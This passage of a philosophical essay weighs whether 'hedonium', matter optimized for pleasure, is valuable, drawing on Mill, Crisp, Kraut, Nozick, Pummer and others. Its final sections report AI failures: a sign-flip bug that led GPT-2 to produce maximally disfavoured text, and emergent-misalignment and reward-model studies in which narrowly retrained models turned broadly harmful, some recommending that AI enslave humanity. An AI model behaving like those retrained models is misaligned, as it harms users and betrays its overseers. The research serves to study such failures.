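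As Crisp reads Mill, the preferences of competent judges are only evidence about which pleasure is better, and the judges can be wrong. Competence also takes more than bare experience. For example, someone who enjoys reading Hegel only because it reminds them of a beautiful lecturer isn't a competent judge of philosophy. People often worry that a bookish judge may never have enjoyed bodily pleasures properly, but Crisp says he knows philosophers who seem to appreciate both kinds of pleasure.

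This worry is much more serious for hedonium, because nobody has been both a human and a stripped-down mind. Crisp admits that the test is hard to apply even to a pig, since no judge has lived a pig's life. But people eat, sleep and play much as pigs do, so they have some idea of what that life is like. A person might get some idea of hedonium from drugs or meditation, but would need memory and judgment to compare it with anything else. If engineers switched those faculties off completely for an hour, the person could not report anything about the experience afterward.

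The program can't be the judge either. Richard Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, imagines a three-year-old who chooses a machine that gives her nothing but the taste of chocolate cake. Every two years she comes out and chooses again, and she always picks cake, because she has never known anything better. We learn very little from her choices about how cake compares with friendship or music.

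Mill's wording also limits the test, because his judges refuse only amounts of the lower pleasure that *their nature* can hold, which for a human is at most a lifetime's worth. Someone's preference for poetry over seventy years of warm baths therefore doesn't show whether they would also prefer it to a galaxy of bliss.

### Is Mill still a hedonist?

Bentham's followers could answer Carlyle by saying that poetry is usually a better choice than push-pin, a simple children's game, because it produces a greater quantity of pleasure overall. A poem might console its reader years later. On this view, poetry seems better in itself only because we associate it with such effects. This is a plausible account of many of our preferences, but it gives hedonists no reason to build minds that enjoy poetry. A blissful program has no later life for a poem to improve, so if a chip can produce the same amount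 of pleasure from push-pin with less compute, Bentham should choose push-pin.

Mill wanted to say more than this, but critics have long argued that he could do so only by giving up hedonism. If higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, they differ from lower ones only in quantity, and the pleasure of enough push-pin will outweigh that of any poem. If they are better for some other reason, such as being noble, then pleasantness isn't the only thing that makes an experience good.

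Crisp thinks the charge begs the question. Mill can say that how pleasant an experience is depends on its nature as well as its intensity and length. If asked why, he can say that it just does, as Bentham would have to say about intensity. But Crisp still finds it hard to see why nobility, if it can make a pleasure more valuable, can't also add something to a life when nobody enjoys it. He ends up rejecting hedonism.

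The dispute affects what hedonium would be. If Mill's hedonism is coherent and true, Bostrom's AI removes some of the best pleasures when it removes language and memory, and the most pleasure per joule might come from minds complex enough to appreciate a symphony. If Mill's critics are right, people who prefer those minds value something besides pleasure.

### Haydn and the oyster

The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart argued the opposite in 1927. As Kraut recounts, McTaggart compared a million-year human life, full of knowledge, virtue and love, with an "oyster-like" life that has hardly any consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He concluded that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and a million times better if it lasted longer still.

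Crisp posed this question as a choice between two lives. You are a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, be popular and successful, and die at 77. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but the angel will make its life as long as you like. The oyster never gets bored, and its pleasure never fades.

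Suppose Haydn's life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains 1. Haydn's total over 77 years is 77,000, so the oyster overtakes him after 77,000 years. Bentham would have to choose the oyster's life if it lasted longer than that. Many people think no length of time could make the oyster's life better than Haydn's.

Kraut considers several ways to defend their answer. The oyster's pleasures may not add up over time, because it has no idea of itself as lasting until tomorrow. They may also stop being good for it after a while, or each may add less than the one before. None of these possibilities clearly counts against hedonium, which can consist of separate minds that each feel bliss once, so no single life has to keep improving.

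Kraut's preferred answer is that goods belong to different orders, and that enough of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one. This would count against hedonium. Similarly, a student who writes a few A papers is a better student than one who writes any number of C papers. Kraut says he needs no further explanation, because his experience of mild tastes and of life's great goods makes the judgment self-evident.

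But the pleasure Kraut experienced and found inferior was bland, whereas hedonium's bliss would be as intense as engineers could make it. Someone could reject the oyster's life because its pleasure is so faint and still accept a life of ecstasy. Crisp makes a broader claim, that a human life is usually better than a pig's however intense the pig's enjoyments are. That claim does apply to hedonium, but the oyster thought experiment gives it much less support. We may also be reacting partly to what Haydn did for other people, which the soul is supposed to ignore.

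Some utilitarians choose the oyster. *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, a blog post, claims that an oyster that lives forever is better off than someone with any finite amount of utility. It argues that a vast enough amount of utility would be worth an enormous period of torment, but nothing in Haydn's life apart from its utility would be, so the oyster's life must be better. The argument depends on the claim that endless mild pleasure outweighs any finite amount of a higher pleasure, which Mill would reject.

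### A large multiple or no exchange rate?

Crisp points out that Mill conflated the idea that quality matters with the idea that no amount of a lower pleasure can equal a higher one. Someone could accept the first idea and still hold that Haydn's life is only two, or many thousand, times as good as the oyster's. Whether hedonium is better than a civilization depends heavily on which of these ideas is right.

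Suppose a complex pleasure counts *k* times as much as a simple one and takes *c* times as much computation. If a computer can produce *N* simple pleasures, it can produce *N*/*c* complex ones instead, which are worth *kN*/*c*. Simple minds therefore do better whenever

*c* > *k*

In the worked example of computing requirements, the cautious design used half a brain's operations and the bold design used 100,000 times fewer. The table assumes that a person's pleasure and the program's are equally intense and fill the same share of the time.

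| Value of a complex pleasure | If it costs twice as much | If it costs 100,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| The same as a simple one (*k* = 1) | Simple minds win by 2 to 1 | Simple minds win by 100,000 to 1 |
| 1,000 times as much | Complex minds win by 500 to 1 | Simple minds win by 100 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 times as much | Complex minds win by 500,000 to 1 | Complex minds win by 10 to 1 |
| More than any number of simple ones | Complex minds always win | Complex minds always win |

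Complex minds can therefore still lose when their pleasures are worth a large multiple of simple ones, if engineers can remove enough of the mind. They are guaranteed to win only in the last row. In *Millian Superiorities*, Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz call one thing superior to another if a single instance of it is better than any number of instances of the other.

Superiority of this kind is hard to accept. If one of Haydn's pleasures is better than any amount of bliss, it would be right to give up a galaxy of hedonium so that one more person could enjoy one more symphony. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that on one version of the idea, even a small chance of the higher good can be better than any lottery for the lower one. A one-in-a-billion chance of the symphony could then justify giving up the galaxy.

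Crisp accepts that some pleasures are superior to others but thinks Mill went too far. He would give up a mild massage of any length to read all of Jane Austen. But he thinks it rational to skip *Northanger Abbey* in return for a huge and varied supply of lower pleasures, provided he can read the rest. Someone who reasons this way about a galaxy could want one flourishing civilization and hedonium everywhere else.

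### Making a pleasure worse in tiny steps

Superiority also leads to a puzzle about small differences. Haydn's pleasure in conducting one of his symphonies could be made very slightly worse, perhaps by dulling his sense of how one phrase answers another, and then slightly worse again, until all that remains is the oyster's warm bath. If Haydn's pleasure is better than any number of the oyster's, quantity must stop making up for quality somewhere in this sequence. It is hard to say where, because each pleasure is only slightly worse than the one before.

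Suppose that at every step, two of the slightly worse pleasures are at least as good as one of the slightly better. Then two pleasures from the second stage can replace Haydn's, four from the third can replace those two, and so on. After 100 steps, 2¹⁰⁰ oyster pleasures, or about 10³⁰, are at least as good as Haydn's. The same reasoning works with a thousand or a billion in place of two. Avoiding the conclusion seems to require a step where one pleasure is better than any number of pleasures that are barely noticeably worse.

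Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that this argument relies on a hidden assumption, which they call Independence. It assumes that replacing each pleasure with two slightly worse ones is acceptable no matter how many such pleasures there already are. If Independence is false, the first pleasure in a sequence can be superior to the last even if none is superior to the next.

Their example has three pleasures, worth 5, 3 and 2 on their own. Each extra pleasure of the same kind adds half as much as the one before.

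| | Value of one | Value of two | Value of three | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Middle | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Worst | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One of the best pleasures (worth 5) is better than any number of the worst (worth at most 4 in total). But quantity can make up for each step down in quality, since three of the middle kind are better than one of the best, and three of the worst are better than one of the middle kind.

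A weaker kind of break remains. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call one thing *weakly* superior to another if *enough* of it is better than any number of the other. In the table, two of the best pleasures (7.5) beat any number of the middle kind (at most 6). They prove that any sequence like Haydn's must contain a step like this, with or without Independence. If there were none, then for any collection of pleasures at one stage, some number from the next stage would be at least as good. Going down the sequence, we could match any number of Haydn's pleasures with enough of the oyster's, which contradicts the claim that Haydn's are superior. The proof assumes that for any two collections, either one is better or they are equally good, and that these rankings are transitive.

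So at some point, enough pleasures of one kind must be better than any number of pleasures that are almost as good, a relation called weak superiority. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz disagree about what follows. One option is that small losses never add up to a radical one, so Haydn's pleasure was never superior. The other is that weak superiority is a less dramatic difference than it sounds, and can hold between two pleasures that are nearly the same. *Millian superiorities and the repugnant conclusion* argues that weak superiority isn't a radical difference in value unless values add up, in which case it is equivalent to strong superiority.

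Giving up Independence would be a major concession for a total hedonist, because the value of each extra program's bliss would then have to shrink towards zero. This raises the same problems as Kent's view that repeated lives add less value. Total hedonists who keep simple addition should accept that enough simple pleasure outweighs any complex pleasure.

### Muzak and potatoes

The worry behind Mill's reply also explains some of the resistance to Parfit's repugnant conclusion. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (2004) imagines an enormous population whose lives are painless but drab, with nothing to enjoy but "muzak and potatoes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists McTaggart among those who came close to the conclusion before Parfit.

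Parfit tentatively answers with a view he calls perfectionism. He imagines reaching the drab world in stages, losing Mozart's music in the first, Haydn's in the second, Venice in the third, and so on. According to perfectionism, losing one of the best things in life makes the world worse even if the change brings the people affected a great net benefit, so we should not take even the first step.

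Perfectionism needs some limit, because curing a painful disease is also a great benefit, and few people would give up a cure to save Mozart's music. It also faces the sequence argument, since a world that has lost Mozart but kept Haydn is still very good. Perfectionism may not rule out much hedonium, because Parfit's principle is about losing the best things, and turning lifeless planets into hedonium destroys no music. Hedonium is also much less like muzak than the drab lives are, and it preserves one of the best things in life if the most sublime feeling possible is among them.

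### Does sophistication make pleasure stronger?

A hedonist who denies that pleasures differ in quality could still favour complex minds if those minds had more intense pleasures. Kraut describes how memory and anticipation shape our experience of music, because we hear each note in light of earlier ones and expect others to follow. A person looking at a great painting may feel curiosity, several subtle emotions and delight in the colours at once. People also savour pleasures and find some of them meaningful, whereas an oyster can do none of these things.

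Kraut, though, claims that such experiences are richer, not that they contain more pleasure. He compares pleasure to the spices in a meal, which may be necessary for a good dinner but aren't all that makes it good. A hedonist values only the pleasure. If sophistication adds variety without changing the amount of pleasure, a hedonist can value it only as a way to prevent boredom, which a stripped-down mind can't feel.

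Sophistication could also weaken pleasure by making distraction possible. A person at a concert may be thinking about the last train home, while a mind with no other thoughts has nothing to distract it from its pleasure. But that pleasure might still be faint.

Even if savouring strengthens pleasure, an engineer may be able to get the same increase with less computation. Suppose anticipation and memory triple the pleasure of a piece of music but take a hundred times as much computation. The engineer should leave them out and run a hundred simple minds instead, or make the simple pleasure stronger. For a hedonist, complex minds have a lasting advantage only if simple pleasures have a low maximum strength, and thought can raise that maximum by a larger factor than it raises the computation required.

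We can't learn from animal experiments whether there is such a ceiling. Berridge's group could show that a drug made a rat "like" sugar more than it had before, but nobody has a scale for comparing the rat's enjoyment with a person's. Rethink Priorities' estimates don't provide one either, because the researchers inferred intensity from animals' abilities, including sophisticated ones.

People can at least tell us how they feel. The amnesic patients had fairly normal minds and could follow the funny films, so their happiness is weak evidence about simple minds. Meditators' reports of intense bliss with little thought or sense of self are better evidence that pleasure can be both simple and strong. But their bliss may depend on a sophisticated skill, since they spent years training their attention.

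A more direct experiment would give people the same chocolate after a week of looking forward to it, with no warning, or while they did mental arithmetic. If those who had waited rated it highest, that would show that thought can amplify pleasure in a human brain. A brain without thoughts might still reach the same level in some other way. The ratings might also reflect both how good the chocolate felt and how worthwhile it seemed, and Mill and Bentham disagreed about whether those are the same thing.

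## What would be missing if pleasure is not the only good?

Mill and Bentham disagreed about which pleasures are best, but both thought that only pleasure makes a life go well. Philosophers who reject that view may still face a version of the hedonium problem. On any theory of welfare, some arrangement of matter produces the most welfare per joule, and it can be just as strange as hedonium.

### Minds that wish for fourteen stars

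If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the most efficient way to produce it is to build minds whose wishes are already true, such as Shulman and Bostrom's example of a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist. A designer could get around most of the conditions that preference theorists might add.

Requiring wishes to be reasonable would exclude an obsessive wish to count blades of grass, and probably the wish for fourteen stars too. But few people would call it unreasonable to want love, knowledge, company or success, and Shulman and Bostrom argue that virtual reality could easily provide close analogues of these. For example, a designer could build minds in pairs, each wanting only the other's company, and keep each pair together.

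If the owner has to endorse a wish for it to count, a programmer can add a second wish to have the first. A mind that cares about its wishes as we do, feeling stress when things go badly and joy when they go well, is harder to build because it may have to be conscious. But a mind that feels constant joy about the number of stars is closer to hedonium than to a person.

Parfit gave a more careful answer. He imagined someone who addicts you to a drug that gives you no pleasure and supplies you with it for life. Your strong desire for the drug would always be satisfied, but it is hard to believe you would be better off. Parfit suggested that our preferences about our lives as a whole are what count, and most of us would prefer a life without the addiction. This is a good reason not to replace the wishes of people who already exist. It is little reason not to create new minds, because a designer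 can build in a preference for a whole life spent wishing for stars.

On a stricter view, a wish is like a debt, and satisfying it only brings the balance back to zero. Minds that wish for fourteen stars would then add no value, but neither would anyone else. Since most people die with some wishes unmet, nearly every birth would make the world worse. Singer rejected the comparison with debt because of this implication.

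A designer might also try to make preferences stronger instead of easier to satisfy. Standard decision theory defines the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences, so it can't be used to determine whether Ann wants tea more than Ben wants coffee. Some theorists avoid this problem by giving every agent's preferences equal weight. A builder of utilitronium who accepted this method would build thermostats, because, as Shulman and Bostrom object, a thermostat might then count as much as a psychologically complex mind.

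A preference theorist could insist that we create only minds that want things like friendship and beauty. That would exclude the star-wishers, but it would rely on a judgment about what is worth wanting, which a pure preference theory doesn't include.

### Compressed friendship

Objective list theories hold that certain goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, benefit a person whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship might consist of loyalty, an understanding of each other's personality and interests, and a shared history, which a designer could combine in the most efficient form. The philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas measure achievement by how much practical reasoning goes into it, so for them the best achievements meet challenging goals through plans that divide into ever more intricate sub-plans. A digital "super-achiever"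 could pursue such plans without ever losing interest. Virtue might be even easier to produce, because a digital mind could start life knowing what is right and always wanting to do it.

Suppose a designer follows a list of friendship's features literally. Two programs each store an accurate description of the other and a log of their past messages, and a rule prevents either from betraying the other. An objective list theorist will probably say this isn't friendship, perhaps because the programs don't enjoy each other's company, or because neither has ever given anything up for the other. The designer can add those features, then cut whatever the theorist hasn't mentioned. The final design may be far richer than Bostrom's blissful program and take far more computation, but it will still lack anything the theorist forgot to list that makes friendship valuable.

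### Nozick's experience machine

Philosophers who think that something besides pleasure is good for us often cite another of Nozick's thought experiments. A machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are floating in a tank. In the 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, friendly aliens provide the machines, everyone else may use one too, and you forget having entered. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life, and thought that you shouldn't. Bramble (2016), *Experience Machine*, reads Nozick as concluding that hedonism and desire theories are both false, and that well-being includes something like an ability to interact with reality.

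Most people do refuse. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) reports giving an earlier version of the case to 79 first-year university students, 66 of whom (84%) chose reality.

They may have refused because they were attached to the life they already had, rather than because it was real. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the choice. He gave students a story in which they had been living in a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. Each version went to 24 students. In one, their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 87% preferred to stay in the machine. In another, they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and half still preferred to stay. De Brigard concluded that people dislike abandoning the life they know, whether it is real or virtual.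 In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), he also mentions risk aversion.

The encyclopedia article reports that only 13% chose reality but doesn't mention the prison, which makes attachment to the status quo look stronger than it was. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that students who left De Brigard's machine would also lose everyone they thought they knew, so those who chose to stay may have been protecting their relationships.

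Weijers designed a case to reduce the attachment. A stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, and had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. He must now choose permanently between life in the machine and life outside it, and he will forget having chosen. Of 77 students, about 55% said the machine would be best for him, compared with 16% who chose the machine in Nozick's version. In conference slides, Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 12 points of the roughly 40-point difference to removing the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions. One such distraction was that about a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine didn't accept the story as told, and worried, for example, that the machine would break down.

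Weijers then asked 140 Americans whether a permanent place in an experience machine would be best for them, and 42% said yes. He asked another 101 the same question but added that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own, and 68% said yes. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that much of what people want from reality is the company of particular people. That doesn't help hedonism much, since anyone who minds whether their friends are real cares about more than pleasure.

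In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) noticed that Boris's life in the machine was much more enjoyable than his real one. Someone could choose the machine for him and still think reality was good for him, if they thought the extra pleasure was worth more. Rowland therefore used a scenario in which the two lives were equally happy, and 73 of 81 people recruited online said Boris should choose the real one.

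The encyclopedia article objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. People who thought so should also have split about evenly between the two answers. A bigger problem is that Boris loses no pleasure by living the real life, so even someone who is 99% sure that hedonism is true should choose it for him, just in case. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that a real life can help other people, which may influence our judgment even when we try to consider only what is good for the person living it. So Rowland's result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but not that they give it much.

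The experience machine is also far more attractive than hedonium. It at least provides the *experience* of friendship and discovery, which Bostrom's program leaves out, so someone could happily plug in and still see no point in hedonium. Attachment to the status quo cannot explain a reluctance to turn lifeless planets into hedonium, because nobody would have to leave a familiar life.

In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% accepted the experience machine but 53% accepted a pill that changed how they felt without changing how they perceived the world. People seem to mind losing contact with the world more than they mind unearned pleasure, and hedonium has no contact with the world.

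### The 162,329th table leg

Yudkowsky has long argued that people want more than happiness. He would want to make a real scientific discovery as well as enjoy it, so a pill that gave him only the enjoyment wouldn't be enough. In *Complex Novelty*, he discusses Peer, a digital person in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* whose software gives him a new passion at random intervals. Peer has studied the brain for 67 years and written over three hundred comic operas, and now he carves table legs. He has made 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

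Yudkowsky finds this horrifying. Once Peer can make himself love table legs, he might as well get his pleasure from tic-tac-toe, or become a motionless blob having fantastic orgasms. The latest table leg taught Peer nothing he hadn't learned from the earlier ones, and Yudkowsky thinks fun involves learning. He also thinks learning uses up fun. Your first Rubik's Cube can teach you a general idea, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and disturbs little else. A larger cube is still a challenge, but you can't discover that idea twice. Novelty therefore has to be complex. Each table leg has a different grain, but Peer can't learn anything from those differences.

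Yudkowsky thinks a clever mind probably wouldn't soon run out of things to learn, because a larger mind can enjoy problems that a smaller one can't understand. A chimpanzee will never get bored of the ideas behind a Rubik's Cube, but only because it can't understand or enjoy them. Even if the number of enjoyable problems grew only with the square of a mind's size, he expects there would be far more than anyone could get through.

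Several readers were unconvinced. One couldn't see why solving yet another irrelevant maths problem was any better than carving another table leg. Another found an eternity of useless theorems more horrifying than orgasmium. A third defended the ordinary pleasure of making things, which doesn't have to be educational. I think they are at least right that learning can be pointless and that repetition can be worthwhile.

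Novelty is also easy to produce if an experience only has to be new to the mind that has it. An engineer could have a mind solve a Rubik's Cube for the first time, then erase its memory and start again, so that every solution felt like a thrilling discovery. Anyone who dislikes this design must think variety matters even when nobody notices its absence.

One way to express that thought is to let each repetition of a state add less value than the one before. Suppose the first copy is worth one unit and the *n*th copy is worth 1/*n*. A billion copies would then be worth about 21 units in total, less than 22 different states worth one unit each. A designer who accepted this rule would still fill the galaxy with hedonium, but with as many kinds of bliss as possible. The rule also has the same problem with identical agonies as Kent's doubts about repeated lives.

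### A marriage proposal on a loop

The EA Forum essay that distinguished creating pleasure from creating happy lives gives the example of a computer that simulates a man about to propose to his girlfriend, then her saying yes, and repeats this forever. The computer would produce a great deal of pleasure without simulating the years that led up to the proposal, but nobody in the loop would grow older, learn anything or get married.

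Designing for efficiency might also eliminate companionship. The essayist compares simulated people to players of the online game *World of Warcraft*, which slows down when a crowd gathers because each player's computer has to keep track of all the others. If each of 1,000 simulated people needs a mental model of everyone else, the group needs 999,000 models. If each lived alone like Robinson Crusoe, they would need to model only things like trees and rocks. Even if they were somewhat less happy, a designer might get more pleasure from the same computer by keeping them alone.

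In the essayist's most extreme case, the most efficient pleasure is that of an excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold, so the designer repeats that moment across the universe. The essayist would rather have one mildly satisfied Socrates. Some of this reaction may come from imagining the butterfly's pleasure as faint, but the loop example is harder to dismiss this way because many people count its pleasure among the best of their lives.

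A hedonist might reply that consciousness could turn out to require memory, plans and a lasting self, in which case there would be no pleasure without something like a life. The essayist answers by comparing pleasure to GDP. Suppose someone believes that a country's GDP is what ultimately matters, and a critic describes a country where GDP rises while everyone becomes worse off. Saying that such a country will probably never exist doesn't defend the belief, because if you wouldn't care about GDP there, you never valued it for its own sake. Likewise, if you wouldn't want a universe of butterfly moments even supposing that they felt wonderful, pleasure isn't all you value. This argument works only against people who share the essayist's reaction, since a convinced hedonist would want that universe.

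The hedonist could instead count pleasure only when it is part of a life. But this restriction would need a reason, which might well be that lives contain something else of value. It could also exclude the pleasures of some animals. In the discussion below the post, the essayist suggests that objective list theorists can defend this kind of restriction more easily. It sounds reasonable to say that knowledge is valuable in a human but not in a language model, and less reasonable to say that pleasure is valuable in a human but not in a copy that exists for a moment.

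Preferences probably have the same problem. A mind sophisticated enough to want things might also want not to be reset right after getting them, but a designer could leave that desire out.

### Pummer's lopsided lives

Pluralists usually agree that pleasure is one of the things that are good for us, so they have to say how good a life is if it contains an enormous amount of pleasure and nothing else. If different goods simply add up, such a life can be extremely good. A pluralist should then choose hedonium whenever pleasure takes so little compute that it outweighs the other goods the same compute could produce, just as simple pleasures could outweigh complex ones.

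Yudkowsky would reject this because he thinks human value is fragile. A machine that shared all our values except our dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience forever, and he thinks that losing this one value would lose nearly everything. That can't be true if goods simply add up and the others remain, so his view requires them to combine in some other way.

*Lopsided Lives* (Pummer 2017), which argues for hedonism, shows that it is hard to limit how good a lopsided life can be without awkward consequences. Pummer's cases are the reverse of hedonium: lives with no pleasure, a great deal of pain, and vast amounts of knowledge, friendship and other goods. Many pluralists would say that such a life can't be better than some limit, however much knowledge it contains. Suppose the limit applies to lives with at least 1,000 units of pain. Two people have almost identical lives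 without pleasure, but one has 1,000 units of pain and the other has 999.99. If we keep increasing their knowledge by the same amount, the first life can never exceed the limit, while the second can become as good as we like. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity, and finds it very hard to believe that such a small difference in pain could matter so much.

A pluralist might say that the threshold is vague. Pummer replies that, on a leading theory of vagueness, some pair of nearly identical lives still falls on opposite sides of it, though it is indeterminate which pair.

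A reversed version of the argument applies to hedonium. Suppose a life without knowledge can't be better than some limit, however blissful it is, but a life with a little knowledge can. An engineer would then teach each program the minimum, perhaps only that two is an even number, because that could make the hedonium vastly more valuable.

Requiring a balance between goods leads to similar trouble. The table compares three ways of combining pleasure (*P*) and knowledge (*K*).

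| Life | Add: *P* + *K* | Multiply: √(*P* × *K*) | Take the smaller of *P* and *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ units of pleasure, no knowledge | 10¹⁸ | 0 | 0 |
| 10¹⁸ units of pleasure, a millionth of a unit of knowledge | about 10¹⁸ | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| 100 units of each | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Multiplying pleasure by knowledge makes pure hedonium worthless, much as Yudkowsky's view suggests. But adding a millionth of a unit of knowledge makes the hedonium 10,000 times as good as the balanced life. Counting only the smaller of the two amounts avoids this, but then extra pleasure adds nothing once there is more pleasure than knowledge, so a newborn baby with no knowledge would gain nothing from being comfortable.

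Pluralists could instead cap how much one good can contribute to a life's score. Pummer illustrates a problem with this using four painless lives that each contain 100 units of pleasure, where other goods can contribute at most 1,000. An increase from 5 units of those goods to 200 raises their contribution from 300 to 999, while an increase from 500 units to 20 million raises it only from 999.99 to 999.999. Pummer finds it implausible that the far larger increase should matter so much less. With a similar cap on pleasure, a supremely blissful mind could lose most of its bliss and be hardly any worse off.

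A cap on how much pleasure counts in each life wouldn't prevent hedonium, because a designer could replace one long life with a million short ones, each just below the cap. To prevent this, the cap would have to apply to the total pleasure in the universe. But then, once there were enough happy beings, it would hardly matter whether any others were happy.

Hedonists face a version of this problem too, because they care about both the intensity and the duration of pleasure. A hedonist who thinks that no length of faint pleasure could be better than a thousand years of ecstasy also needs a threshold or a cap. Pummer thinks hedonists can give up that intuition without much loss. He also suspects that reversed versions of his argument will be weaker than the original. That seems plausible here, since it is easier to believe that agony ruins a life full of knowledge than that ignorance ruins a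 life full of bliss. A pluralist can therefore avoid the dilemma by accepting that there is no limit to how good a life of pure bliss can be, but then loses this objection to hedonium.

### Which objections would a better design meet?

An engineer could meet some of these objections and still fill the universe with nothing but optimized pleasure. The program could run through a trillion different kinds of bliss to avoid sameness, and the engineer could add memory and a simple story so that its moments form a life. Each addition would take more computation.

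Nozick's objection is harder to meet, because it applies to any design that optimizes only for how things feel, including a beautiful simulated world whose other inhabitants aren't conscious. It has much less force against two digital friends who know what they are and understand each other. The worry about missing features applies to those friends too. If a designer has to produce happy lives, solitary ones may need the least compute, and if friendships are also required, the ones that need the least compute may be hardly recognizable as friendships.

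A critic who wants to rule out every optimum based on a single good has to show that other goods exist and that no amount of the chosen good can make up for losing them. Rowland's survey gives some support to the first claim. Weijers' survey counts against the second when the chosen good is pleasure, since a small majority chose the machine for Boris when it offered him a much more enjoyable life. Rowland explains that choice by supposing that people value reality but value great pleasure more. Someone with those values could reject hedonism and still want hedonium if it produced enough pleasure per joule.

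## How could engineered bliss turn out to be suffering?

Anyone who wants hedonium for its pleasure has to trust its builders to produce pleasure. If they fail, they may just make matter that feels nothing, which wastes resources but hurts nobody. They could also cause suffering on an enormous scale, in at least four ways:

- A sign error reverses the goal, so the system produces as much pain as possible.
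- The engineers are wrong about which states are neutral, and a state they take for mild pleasure is really discomfort.
- The mind is a near miss. Most of it works as intended, but it suffers because of the part that doesn't.
- Somebody makes dolorium on purpose.

### Training with the sign reversed

Researchers at OpenAI once made a sign error like this by accident. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of text in ways people liked. People chose the best of several continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. To keep the language model from drifting into gibberish that happened to score well, the researchers subtracted a penalty that grew as its writing became less like the original model's:

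training score = reward − penalty

A change to the code then flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the model ended up seeking badly rated text while still writing natural English. In effect, the formula became

training score = −reward − penalty

The human raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

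This is an old result from a small model, with 774 million parameters, and we can't infer from one incident how often such bugs occur. But it helps show that a bug can be especially dangerous when it reverses what a system optimizes for and leaves everything else working. The output was as bad as possible for that reason, and would have been harmless rubbish if the bug had also ruined the model's English. A hedonium project with a similar bug could use good hardware and a correct theory of valence to produce agony. The OpenAI researchers could at least read their model's output, but a program that only feels would produce none.

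Researchers have since produced reversals on purpose. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code, and the models also behaved badly in ways unrelated to coding. According to Nature Asia's summary (2026), the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. In some answers it recommended that AI enslave humanity.

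This "emergent misalignment" seems to depend on what the training implies about the model's character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that it largely disappears if the same insecure code is presented as material for a security course. In the paper's own experiment on one open model, blocking internal patterns linked to the model's persona during training cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding those patterns to the untouched model raised its misbehaviour to as much as 45.4%.

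The closest recent parallel to OpenAI's bug involves reward models, which score another model's answers during training. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) retrained a reward model that had always preferred sound advice to harmful advice in their tests. They used 1,000 pairs of answers from one field, medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. In seven other fields, the model then preferred the harmful answer in 86% to 97% of pairs. Its overall score on a standard test of reward models fell by only about five points, so a general breakdown doesn't explain the reversal.

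Puri and Prakash also looked at how the reversal happened inside the model. A reward model turns its internal state into a score by measuring how far that state points in a particular direction. Training barely changed this direction, but it moved the model's representation of harmful advice closer to it. Checking the scoring formula for a stray minus sign would therefore not have revealed the problem.

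These reversals are only partial, though. On open-ended questions, Puri and Prakash's retrained models preferred the harmful answer 17% or 37% of the time, depending on the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that language models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things. If training had reversed a single setting, both groups would probably misbehave in the same way. Measured rates of emergent misalignment also change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The experiments make it more plausible that a narrow error could have broad effects, but they involve deliberate training on bad examples and don't test whether any model feels anything.

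### Where is zero?

An engineer couldn't prevent pain in a program just by making every reward a positive number, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change what the program should do.

Suppose a program runs forever and receives rewards *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on. It uses a discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a course of action is the expected total of

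*V* = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

If we add a constant *c* to every reward, the new value is

*V*′ = *V* + *c*(1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …) = *V* + *c* / (1 − *γ*)

Adding a constant *c* to every reward changes the total by the same amount whatever the program does, so the best course of action is still the best. A *c* that is large enough in either direction makes the rewards all positive or all negative.

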